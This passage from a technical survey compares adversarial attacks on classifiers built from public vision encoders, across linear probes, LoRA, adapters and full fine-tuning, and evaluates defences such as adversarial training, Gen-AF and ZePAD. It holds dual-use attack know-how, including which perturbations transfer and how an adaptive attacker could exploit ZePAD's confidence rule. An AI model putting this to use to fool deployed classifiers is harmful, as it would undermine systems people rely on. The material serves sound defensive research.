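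Zhou and colleagues tested AdvEncoder, their generator-based universal attack, on fully fine-tuned MoCo v2+ classifiers, using ten classes from each of their four downstream datasets. They concluded that the attack still performed excellently. The evidence is limited, because it covers only one of their 14 training methods and they present the results as graphs without exact figures. They also treat fine-tuning as a defence that uses "a small amount of data", so the fine-tuned models may have stayed close to the public weights. In a second, perhaps more demanding experiment, they fine-tuned a MoCo v2 ResNet50 for object detection and segmentation on COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, and report that AdvEncoder succeeded there too.

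Ban and Dong found that longer fine-tuning can make a classifier more vulnerable. On STL-10, it cut accuracy under their attack from 55% to 29%, so any growth in the victim's sensitivity to the attack's patterns can outweigh its growing distance from the attacker's copy of the public encoder.

In the video attacks by Lu and colleagues, however, AdaTAD, whose encoder was tuned, resisted better than the three models with frozen encoders. This hints that tuning helps, but AdaTAD also differs from those three in its design, so tuning may not be the whole reason.

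### Do fragile encoders make fragile classifiers?

Çağatan and colleagues examined whether encoders that resist attacks on ImageNet still resist them after tuning, using eight ResNet-50 encoders and nine downstream datasets. They measured vulnerability as the share of clean accuracy that a classifier lost under attack, averaged over many attacks.

The attacks reduced the accuracy of fully fine-tuned classifiers less than that of linear probes. Per-image attacks removed 60% of the accuracy of linear probes on average and 49% of that of fine-tuned models. Universal patterns removed 49% and 43%, respectively.

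Çağatan and colleagues then checked whether the encoders ranked in the same order of vulnerability on ImageNet and on the downstream tasks. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings were identical, and 0 would mean they had no relationship.

| Kind of attack | ImageNet and linear probes | ImageNet and fully fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Per image | 0.79 | 0.12 |

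For linear probes, an encoder's record on ImageNet is a good guide to both universal and per-image attacks. After full fine-tuning, it remains a good guide to universal attacks but is almost unrelated to per-image ones. Çağatan and colleagues suggest that universal patterns exploit weaknesses built deep into the network, while fine-tuning can change the weaknesses that per-image attacks use.

In their results for a single-step attack on CIFAR-10, fine-tuning largely reversed the ranking of the eight encoders. Among linear probes, the encoder trained with labels did best, with 43% accuracy under attack, and SwAV did worst, with 19%. After full fine-tuning, SwAV did best, with 80%, and the encoder trained with labels did worst, with 62%. The rank correlation between the two sets of accuracies is about −0.7. Choosing an encoder for fine-tuning by testing linear probes would therefore have been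 worse than choosing at random.

These correlations are uncertain because they come from only eight encoders. The true value behind the 0.12 could be anywhere from roughly −0.6 to 0.8. The 0.88 is less uncertain, but its true value could still be as low as about 0.5, so the contrast between universal and per-image attacks may be smaller than it looks.

Most of the per-image attacks had full access to the victim, including its head and tuned weights, which an outsider wouldn't have. For the universal attacks, Çağatan and colleagues don't say whether they computed each pattern on the public encoder or on the tuned victim, so the correlation of 0.88 can't count as evidence that a pattern computed on a public encoder survives full fine-tuning. If they computed a new pattern on each victim, the correlation shows only that some encoders produce classifiers that are more vulnerable to universal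 perturbations. This reading is a little more likely, because they define a universal perturbation as one made for an entire dataset.

For linear probes this uncertainty largely disappears, at least for attacks that use only the encoder's layers, because the victim's encoder and the public one are identical. The first-layer attack is one of these. Averaged over the eight encoders, it had very different effects on different tasks:

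| Task | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the first-layer attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93% | 13% |
| Cars | 58% | 24% |
| Aircraft | 54% | 27% |
| Caltech-101 (101 kinds of object) | 91% | 69% |

Frozen encoders are the easiest case for an attacker, but the damage still depends on the task. The same encoders failed almost completely on CIFAR-10, where the images are tiny and accuracy again fell most, but kept three quarters of their accuracy on Caltech-101. On average, the universal attacks removed about 75% of the accuracy on CIFAR-10 but only 21% on photographs of pets.

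In segmentation, full fine-tuning didn't help. Çağatan and colleagues trained segmentation models on Pascal VOC, a standard set of photographs, with the encoder either frozen or trainable. With the seven self-supervised encoders, the frozen versions kept an average mIoU of 19–20 under attack, compared with 12–17 for the trainable ones, and were also more accurate on clean images. These attacks used the whole model, so the result shows how robust the victim itself is, not how well perturbations transfer from a public encoder.

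### Published results side by side

The next table lists the main results for classifiers from several studies. Its ranges cover averages for different encoders or for different combinations of surrogate images and task.

| Attack | Encoders | Victim's training | Budget | Surrogate images | What the rate counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kowalczuk and colleagues, per image | DINO and DINOv2 | Linear probe | 8/255 | None | Errors on CIFAR-10 | 96–99% |
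| Zhou and colleagues, noise | ResNet18, trained on ImageNet | Linear probe | 10/255 | CIFAR-10 or ImageNet | Probably changed labels | 57–85% |
| Zhou and colleagues, patch | ResNet18, trained on ImageNet | Linear probe | 3% of the image | CIFAR-10 or ImageNet | Probably changed labels | 89–99% |
| Lei and colleagues, targeted | ResNet18, trained on CIFAR-10 | Frozen encoder, trained head | Not stated | Three sets | Target's label | 61–100% |
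| Lei and colleagues, targeted | Six of the same encoders | Full fine-tuning | Not stated | Three sets | Target's label on STL-10 | 84–100% |
| Zheng and colleagues, per image | MAE, DINO and AugReg | LoRA | 10/255 | None | Errors | 94–96% |
| Zheng and colleagues, per image | MAE, DINO and AugReg | AdaptFormer | 10/255 | None | Errors | 95–96% |
| Zheng and colleagues, per image | MAE, DINO and AugReg | Full fine-tuning | 10/255 | None | Errors | 88–96% |
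| First-layer pattern, tested by Zheng and colleagues | MAE, DINO and AugReg | LoRA | 10/255 | ImageNet | Errors | 46–95% |
| First-layer pattern, tested by Zheng and colleagues | MAE, DINO and AugReg | AdaptFormer | 10/255 | ImageNet | Errors | 48–95% |
| First-layer pattern, tested by Zheng and colleagues | MAE, DINO and AugReg | Full fine-tuning | 10/255 | ImageNet | Errors | 23–95% |
| First-layer pattern with noise images, Ban and Dong | Two SimCLRv2 ResNets and MAE | Full fine-tuning | 12.75/255 | ImageNet | Errors | 72–95% |

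Comparing rows of the table reveals much about the effect of tuning only when the rows come from the same study and use the same attack. AdvEncoder's noise scores 57–85% on linear probes and DTA scores 88–96% on fully fine-tuned models, but this difference doesn't show that linear probes are safer. AdvEncoder uses a single pattern for every image, while DTA fits its perturbation to each one, and the encoders, tasks and measures also differ.

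### Why the rates are hard to compare

Correcting for clean errors changes some of these rates a great deal. Take the first-layer pattern on fully fine-tuned DINO classifiers, which has a published success rate of 23.0%. Without any attack, those classifiers got 11.7% of images wrong, so the pattern added 11.3 points. They classified the other 88.3% of clean images correctly, and the pattern must have spoiled at least 11.3/88.3 of those, or 13%. (The true share may be slightly higher, since the pattern may also have corrected a few mistakes.)

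The same calculation gives 41% for LoRA and 49% for AdaptFormer. The pattern is about 2.5 times as successful against AdaptFormer as against full fine-tuning in the published figures, and nearly four times as successful after the correction. The usual measure therefore understates the effect of tuning here.

The correction matters most when the attack is weak or the task is hard. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, the fully fine-tuned aircraft classifiers already had a clean error of 34% with DINO and 52% with MAE. For a strong attack such as DTA, the correction only lowers the figure on the fully fine-tuned DINO classifiers from 88% to 87%.

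The budgets also differ. Zheng et al. and Zhou et al. used the same budget, Ban and Dong used one more than a quarter larger, and TDAA's is unknown.

Ban and Dong reported only the best stage of each pattern, and Zheng and colleagues only their best settings. This may be less of a problem than it seems, because an attacker can download the same encoder, build classifiers on it and use those to choose settings. When Zheng and colleagues varied the threshold at which DTA stops at the first layer, success peaked at about the same value on different downstream datasets, so at least that choice should carry over to a hidden task. It is unclear whether the best stage of a universal pattern also carries over.

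The encoders range from small research models to ones that people would plausibly deploy. Zhou and colleagues' linear probes on ImageNet encoders classified about 72% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, while Zheng and colleagues' tuned transformers classified about 98% correctly. Attack results on the small encoders may therefore overstate the danger to a good classifier.

Lei and colleagues' main encoders were pretrained on CIFAR-10, which was also the downstream task on which TDAA did best. Users rarely find a public encoder trained on the same images they want to classify, so the results on STL-10 and Animals-10 are closer to what an attacker would face.

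### Newer encoders and deployed services

The comparisons between adapters and full fine-tuning used MAE, DINO and AugReg, encoders published in 2021 and 2022. The attacks on DINOv2 by Kowalczuk and colleagues and by Pulfer and colleagues were very effective, but the classifiers they attacked kept the encoder frozen. These attacks therefore don't show whether fine-tuning DINOv2 would protect a classifier, as it did for the DINO classifier for house numbers, or make little difference, as it did for most other tasks.

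None of these studies compares tuning methods on DINOv3, or on specialist encoders for pathology slides or satellite images. The closest test on unusual images is the infrared patch by Hu and colleagues, but they designed it with access to the tuned encoders. Users of a specialist encoder may train only a head because the encoder is already close to their tasks, though this is a guess. If so, the attacker would have an exact copy of the encoder they use.

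The table also has no results from deployed classification services. Researchers trained all of the victim classifiers themselves and knew which encoder each one contained. The commercial systems in the tests described earlier (Amazon's Titan, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5 mini) have private encoders, so those tests measure whether a perturbation carries over to an unfamiliar network, which is harder than attacking a classifier built on a known one.

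## What lowers the success rate

Ordinary tuning weakens some attacks but barely affects the best per-image attack. A user who wants more protection can process images before they reach the encoder, download an encoder that its publisher has hardened, or tune an ordinary encoder on attacked images. Some of these defences greatly reduce the success of published attacks, but few studies have tested them against an attacker who knows about the defence.

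### Processing the image or pruning the network

The easiest defence is to change the image before classifying it, which may spoil the perturbation. Zhou and colleagues tested this by adding random noise. At a noise level of 0.03, AdvEncoder's universal noise became slightly less effective, and the effectiveness of its patch hardly changed. The classifier's accuracy fell markedly as more random noise was added. They also tried pruning, which removes the network's least important weights, and report that the attack still worked after 10–70% of them were removed. These results appear only as graphs.

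*Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples* tests 19 kinds of image processing, including blurring, JPEG compression and artificial fog, each at five strengths. The victim was a traffic-sign classifier built on an ImageNet-trained ResNet18. AdvEncoder's noise had a success rate above 40% with every kind of processing, even when the processing was at full strength. Ban and Dong's first-layer pattern stayed above 55% with all but Gaussian blur. Fog and snow reduced accuracy on clean images by more than 50% on average, even at the lowest strength.

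This success rate counts changed labels, so if the comparison used unprocessed clean images, heavy fog alone would produce a high rate. The rates at full strength are therefore weak evidence that the perturbation survived the processing. The loss of accuracy on clean images is still reason enough to avoid processing this strong.

Pruning did no better in the same paper. It weakened the attacks only slightly until it had removed 60% of the weights, by which point clean accuracy had dropped by nearly 30%. Distillation, which trains a new network to imitate the old one's outputs, left the average success rate above 50%. So did training only the head on attacked images, which is unsurprising because a new head can redraw the boundaries between classes but can't undo the damage to the embedding.

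In all these tests, the attacker ignored the defence when computing the perturbation. An attacker who knows that the victim blurs every image can include the blur in each PGD step and look for a perturbation that works after blurring. Against such an attacker, the protection may be even smaller than in these tests.

### Encoders trained to resist attack

Adversarial training changes the network instead of the image. For each batch of training images, it first looks for the perturbations that raise the loss most, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. In symbols, it chooses the weights θ to

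minimize the average over images of max loss(θ, x + δ),

where the maximum covers every perturbation δ within the budget. The training has to search for new perturbations as the weights change, which makes it expensive. A publisher can do this once, during pretraining, for everyone who downloads the encoder.

Zheng and colleagues tested classifiers built on XCiT, a vision transformer that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet with a budget of 8/255. All three attacks they tried succeeded less than 30% of the time after full fine-tuning and less than 45% after LoRA. Their own per-image attack, DTA, was still the strongest of the three, but it had averaged 93% and 95% on ordinary encoders. They left out AdaptFormer because it performed poorly on XCiT.

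This test is fairer than most because the attacker computed the perturbations on the hardened encoder itself. If the attacks kept their usual budget of 10/255, they also had a slightly larger budget than the one used in training. The rates count images that were misclassified even without an attack, so they overstate the damage the attacks did.

However, DTA doesn't use the victim's head, and the earlier tests on a hardened DINO encoder showed that an attack using the head can succeed where one without it mostly fails. DTA's low success on XCiT is reassuring for a user whose head stays secret, but it doesn't show that the classifier would withstand an attacker who obtained or imitated the head.

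Adversarial training was a less effective defense when Zhou and colleagues tested it. They hardened a SimCLR encoder on ImageNet and used CIFAR-10 as the downstream task. AdvEncoder's noise became slightly less effective but succeeded again when they made it stronger, and the patch was as effective as before. Training against small pixel changes gives no particular protection against a patch, which can change a few pixels completely. X-Transfer's results on hardened CLIP encoders followed the same pattern.

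Hardening CLIP poses an extra problem because users rely on its image embeddings matching its caption embeddings. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann et al.) introduces FARE, which trains the image encoder to give an attacked image the embedding that the original CLIP gave the clean one. This training needs no labels and is meant to keep the encoder compatible with existing captions and heads. It also directly reduces the embedding shift that attackers without access to the head try to maximize.

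Hardening an encoder usually reduces accuracy on clean images. For example, the probe on the hardened DINO encoder was 3–7 points less accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images than the probes on the ordinary encoders.

### Tuning on attacked images

A user who can't find a suitable hardened encoder can include attacked images when tuning the classifier. How well this works depends heavily on which attack is used to make those images. Zheng and colleagues tuned CIFAR-10 classifiers on images altered by either the first-layer pattern or DTA, then tested each classifier against both attacks. The table shows accuracy in per cent. The rows for ordinary tuning come from their main experiments.

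| Encoder | Attack used in tuning | Clean images | First-layer pattern | DTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AugReg | None | 98.6 | 80.3 | 8.1 |
| AugReg | First-layer pattern | 97.7 | 97.9 | 26.3 |
| AugReg | DTA | 90.5 | 90.5 | 87.8 |
| DINO | None | 98.8 | 91.6 | 25.2 |
| DINO | First-layer pattern | 98.3 | 98.4 | 24.4 |
| DINO | DTA | 89.1 | 89.7 | 88.1 |
| MAE | None | 98.2 | 10.0 | 10.1 |
| MAE | First-layer pattern | 96.5 | 97.1 | 96.3 |
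| MAE | DTA | 96.4 | 93.8 | 94.5 |

Tuning on the first-layer pattern made AugReg and DINO classifiers almost immune to that pattern but left them with only 24–26% accuracy under DTA, which for DINO is no better than no defence. Tuning on DTA's perturbations protected all three encoders against both attacks, with 88–95% accuracy. For MAE, tuning on either attack worked, probably because DTA usually targets that encoder's first layer too.

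The broader protection lowered clean accuracy by 8 points on AugReg and 10 on DINO, but only 2 on MAE. These results cover a single downstream task.

Tuning used a perturbation budget of 4/255, and the protection extended to tests at 10/255. However, some of these classifiers were slightly more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones, so they may have learned to recognize a familiar kind of perturbation rather than become insensitive to small changes in general.

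### Resisting one perturbation and being robust

A classifier is robust on an image if no perturbation within the budget changes its prediction. When one perturbation fails, another might still succeed, so accuracy under any particular attack is only an upper limit on accuracy under the worst possible attack.

For example, an attacker might be able to raise or lower each pixel of a two-pixel image by 1. The correct label leads its rival by 3 points, and changing the pixels by δ₁ and δ₂ changes that lead by 2δ₁ + 2δ₂. The pattern (−1, −1) reduces the lead to −1, so the classifier gets the image wrong. If training on this pattern changes the response to 2δ₁ − 2δ₂, the pattern no longer has any effect, but the classifier is just as fragile as before because (−1, 1) now reduces the lead to −1.

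An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack around it, would look for the new direction. They don't need the victim's weights, because they can download the same encoder, apply the published defence using their own photographs and compute perturbations on the result. The papers on the tuning defences described here don't report trying this attack, so it is unclear whether the perturbations would transfer to the victim's model.

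### Gen-AF

Gen-AF, the defence proposed in *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples*, tries to harden an encoder during tuning without destroying what it learned in pretraining. It works as follows:

1. Use PGD to make an altered copy of every training image.
2. Train the encoder and head to label the altered copies correctly, with a learning rate (which sets the size of each weight adjustment) 50 times smaller for the encoder than for the head.
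3. During this training, also penalize differences between the neighbourhood graphs of the clean and altered images. This is the same kind of graph that AdvCLIP tries to disrupt.
4. For each layer, measure how much a small change to its weights alone can raise the loss on altered images.
5. Select the 20% of layers where this matters least and retrain them on clean images, keeping the others fixed.

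The encoder's small learning rate is essential. When a SimCLR encoder trained on CIFAR-10 was used for the STL-10 task, the first three steps gave 78% clean accuracy, and the last two brought it to 82%. Raising the encoder's learning rate a hundredfold reduced the accuracy after the first three steps to 25%.

Gen-AF's published algorithm makes the altered copies once, before training starts, while standard adversarial training keeps searching for new ones during training. With Gen-AF, the classifier therefore learns from a narrower set of perturbations.

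The main experiments used ten kinds of ResNet18 encoder, six downstream tasks and five universal attacks, all with CIFAR-10 surrogate images. These are the average accuracies in per cent with Gen-AF in place:

| Images | Encoders trained on CIFAR-10 | Encoders trained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 87.2 | 81.1 |
| 2016 universal attack | 84.0 | 74.6 |
| Universal attack with PGD | 84.6 | 79.5 |
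| Feature distance | 75.9 | 73.0 |
| First-layer pattern with noise images | 75.0 | 73.1 |
| AdvEncoder noise | 78.4 | 70.7 |

AdvEncoder's noise changed about 70% of the answers from undefended classifiers built on the ImageNet-trained encoders. With the defence, the noise lowered the classifiers' accuracy by only about ten percentage points.

In some cases, accuracy fell much further than average. With the CIFAR-10-trained NNCLR encoder and a task of 20 ImageNet classes, it fell from 84% on clean images to 14% under the first-layer pattern. With the W-MSE encoder and CIFAR-10 as the task, the feature-distance attack reduced accuracy from 88% to 27%.

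Gen-AF's effect on clean accuracy is harder to judge. With CIFAR-10-trained encoders, it lowered accuracy from 93% to 85% on CIFAR-10 and from 82% to 79% on STL-10. With ImageNet-trained encoders, it appears to have raised accuracy, for instance from 63% to 89% on Animals-10. But the undefended models in that comparison classified only about 72% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, the same as linear probes on similar encoders, so their encoders were probably frozen. If so, much of the gain came simply from training the encoder. Comparing Gen-AF with full fine-tuning on clean images would show how much clean accuracy Gen-AF loses.

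All the attacks on Gen-AF used perturbations computed on public encoders, not on a hardened copy. By default, Gen-AF also trained with the same perturbation budget as the attacker, 10/255. A real defender doesn't know the attacker's budget in advance, and Gen-AF balanced clean and attacked accuracy best when the two budgets matched, though the paper reports that it still helped when they didn't.

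Gen-AF can also be combined with image processing to resist patches. On traffic signs, the combination classified more than 90% of patched images correctly and lost little accuracy on clean images. Here too, the attacker computed the patch without taking the defence into account.

### The Zero-Sacrifice defence

In 2026 Lei and colleagues proposed a defence called ZePAD that they say improves robustness without reducing accuracy on clean images. It combines three encoders. Two are public and are tuned on attacked images, using a loss much like Gen-AF's. The user trains the third from scratch on their own clean images. Each encoder has its own head, and ZePAD takes a weighted average of the three heads' probabilities.

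A head that is more confident gets more weight. If m is the highest probability that a head assigns to any class, its weight is proportional to

m × e^(3(m − 0.5)).

If the three highest probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, the first head gets about 70% of the total weight, compared with 45% with weights proportional to the probabilities. Lei and colleagues expect the third encoder's head to be more confident on clean images and the other two on attacked ones.

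The main test used AdvEncoder's noise with a budget of 10/255. The next table shows average accuracy (%) for 11 kinds of ImageNet-trained encoder.

| Task | Clean, no defence | Clean, ZePAD | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, ZePAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 69.7 | 93.2 | 14.9 | 73.4 |
| STL-10 | 63.7 | 80.6 | 36.0 | 71.0 |
| Animals-10 | 66.0 | 98.0 | 43.0 | 87.1 |
| Traffic signs | 70.1 | 94.3 | 14.2 | 70.1 |
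| 20 ImageNet classes | 50.5 | 72.9 | 23.5 | 62.2 |
| House numbers | 65.2 | 94.4 | 12.8 | 85.8 |

ZePAD's improvement under attack is large, but the comparison exaggerates its improvement on clean images, because the undefended classifiers appear to use frozen encoders while ZePAD includes an encoder trained on the user's own images. When the encoders' training data and the task were both CIFAR-10, clean accuracy barely changed on average, and it fell by nearly four points with the SupCon encoder.

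In another set of tests, the undefended model seems to have combined two public encoders. ZePAD's clean accuracy was lower than that model's on three of the six tasks, by 0.5 to 1.9 points on average. These losses are small, but "zero sacrifice" is therefore too strong.

Much of the protection comes from using several encoders. In a test on Animals-10, an undefended DINO classifier had 35% accuracy under attack. Combining three encoders without adversarial tuning raised this to 59%, and the full defence raised it to 75%. The attacker had computed the noise for only one encoder, so the other two could often outvote that one.

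ZePAD has also been tested against the older universal attacks. The table below shows accuracy in per cent for ZePAD, Gen-AF and TRADES (a standard form of adversarial training) on STL-10 with an ImageNet-trained SimCLR encoder.

| Images | TRADES | Gen-AF | ZePAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 50.8 | 68.7 | 82.1 |
| 2016 universal attack | 50.4 | 64.4 | 77.6 |
| Universal attack with PGD | 50.5 | 68.7 | 76.5 |
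| Feature distance | 51.0 | 65.9 | 72.9 |
| First-layer pattern with noise images | 50.6 | 65.5 | 72.1 |
| AdvEncoder noise | 50.7 | 62.3 | 73.3 |

ZePAD has the highest accuracy in every row because it starts from the highest clean accuracy. The attacks lower its accuracy by 5–10 points, compared with 0–6 for Gen-AF and almost none for TRADES, but the TRADES model is too inaccurate to be useful. The figures for the two older defences match those in the Gen-AF paper, so Lei and colleagues probably copied them instead of repeating the experiments.

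Gen-AF is also reported to reduce clean accuracy from 81.99% to 68.69%, but the first figure is for an encoder trained on CIFAR-10 and the second for one trained on ImageNet. When the pretraining data are the same, Gen-AF improves SimCLR's clean accuracy on STL-10, slightly in one case and by six points in the other.

A user can tune ZePAD's public encoders once and reuse them for several tasks, but this weakens the protection on tasks unlike the tuning data. With encoders pretrained and tuned on CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack was 55% on traffic signs and 59% on house numbers, compared with 75% and 87% after tuning on the task itself. Reusing the encoders made no difference on STL-10. Running three encoders also takes about 30% longer than running one and needs more than twice the memory.

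Larger perturbations weaken ZePAD. Across five encoders on CIFAR-10, average accuracy fell from 79% at 10/255 to 58% at 16/255. A test with adversarially tuned CLIP encoders gave much higher accuracy, including 92% on attacked STL-10 images. But the attacker apparently computed the noise on the small encoders that CLIP was protecting, so the result is weak evidence about attacks on CLIP itself.

Lei and colleagues also tested what they call a white-box attacker, who knows both public encoders. Average accuracy stayed between 52% and 89%, depending on the task, although accuracy with one pair of encoders fell to 31% on the 20 ImageNet classes. This attacker apparently had neither the tuned weights nor the third encoder, so the test is much easier for the defence than a standard white-box attack.

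An attacker who knows about ZePAD's confidence rule could try to exploit it. If a perturbation makes one head assign almost 100% to a wrong label, while the other two each assign 70% to the right label and almost nothing to the wrong one, ZePAD's weighting gives the wrong label about 64% and the right one 25%. Equal weights would give the right label 47% and the wrong one 33%. In the paper's comparison on CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack was 76% with equal weights and 78% with the confidence rule, so the rule adds little against AdvEncoder.
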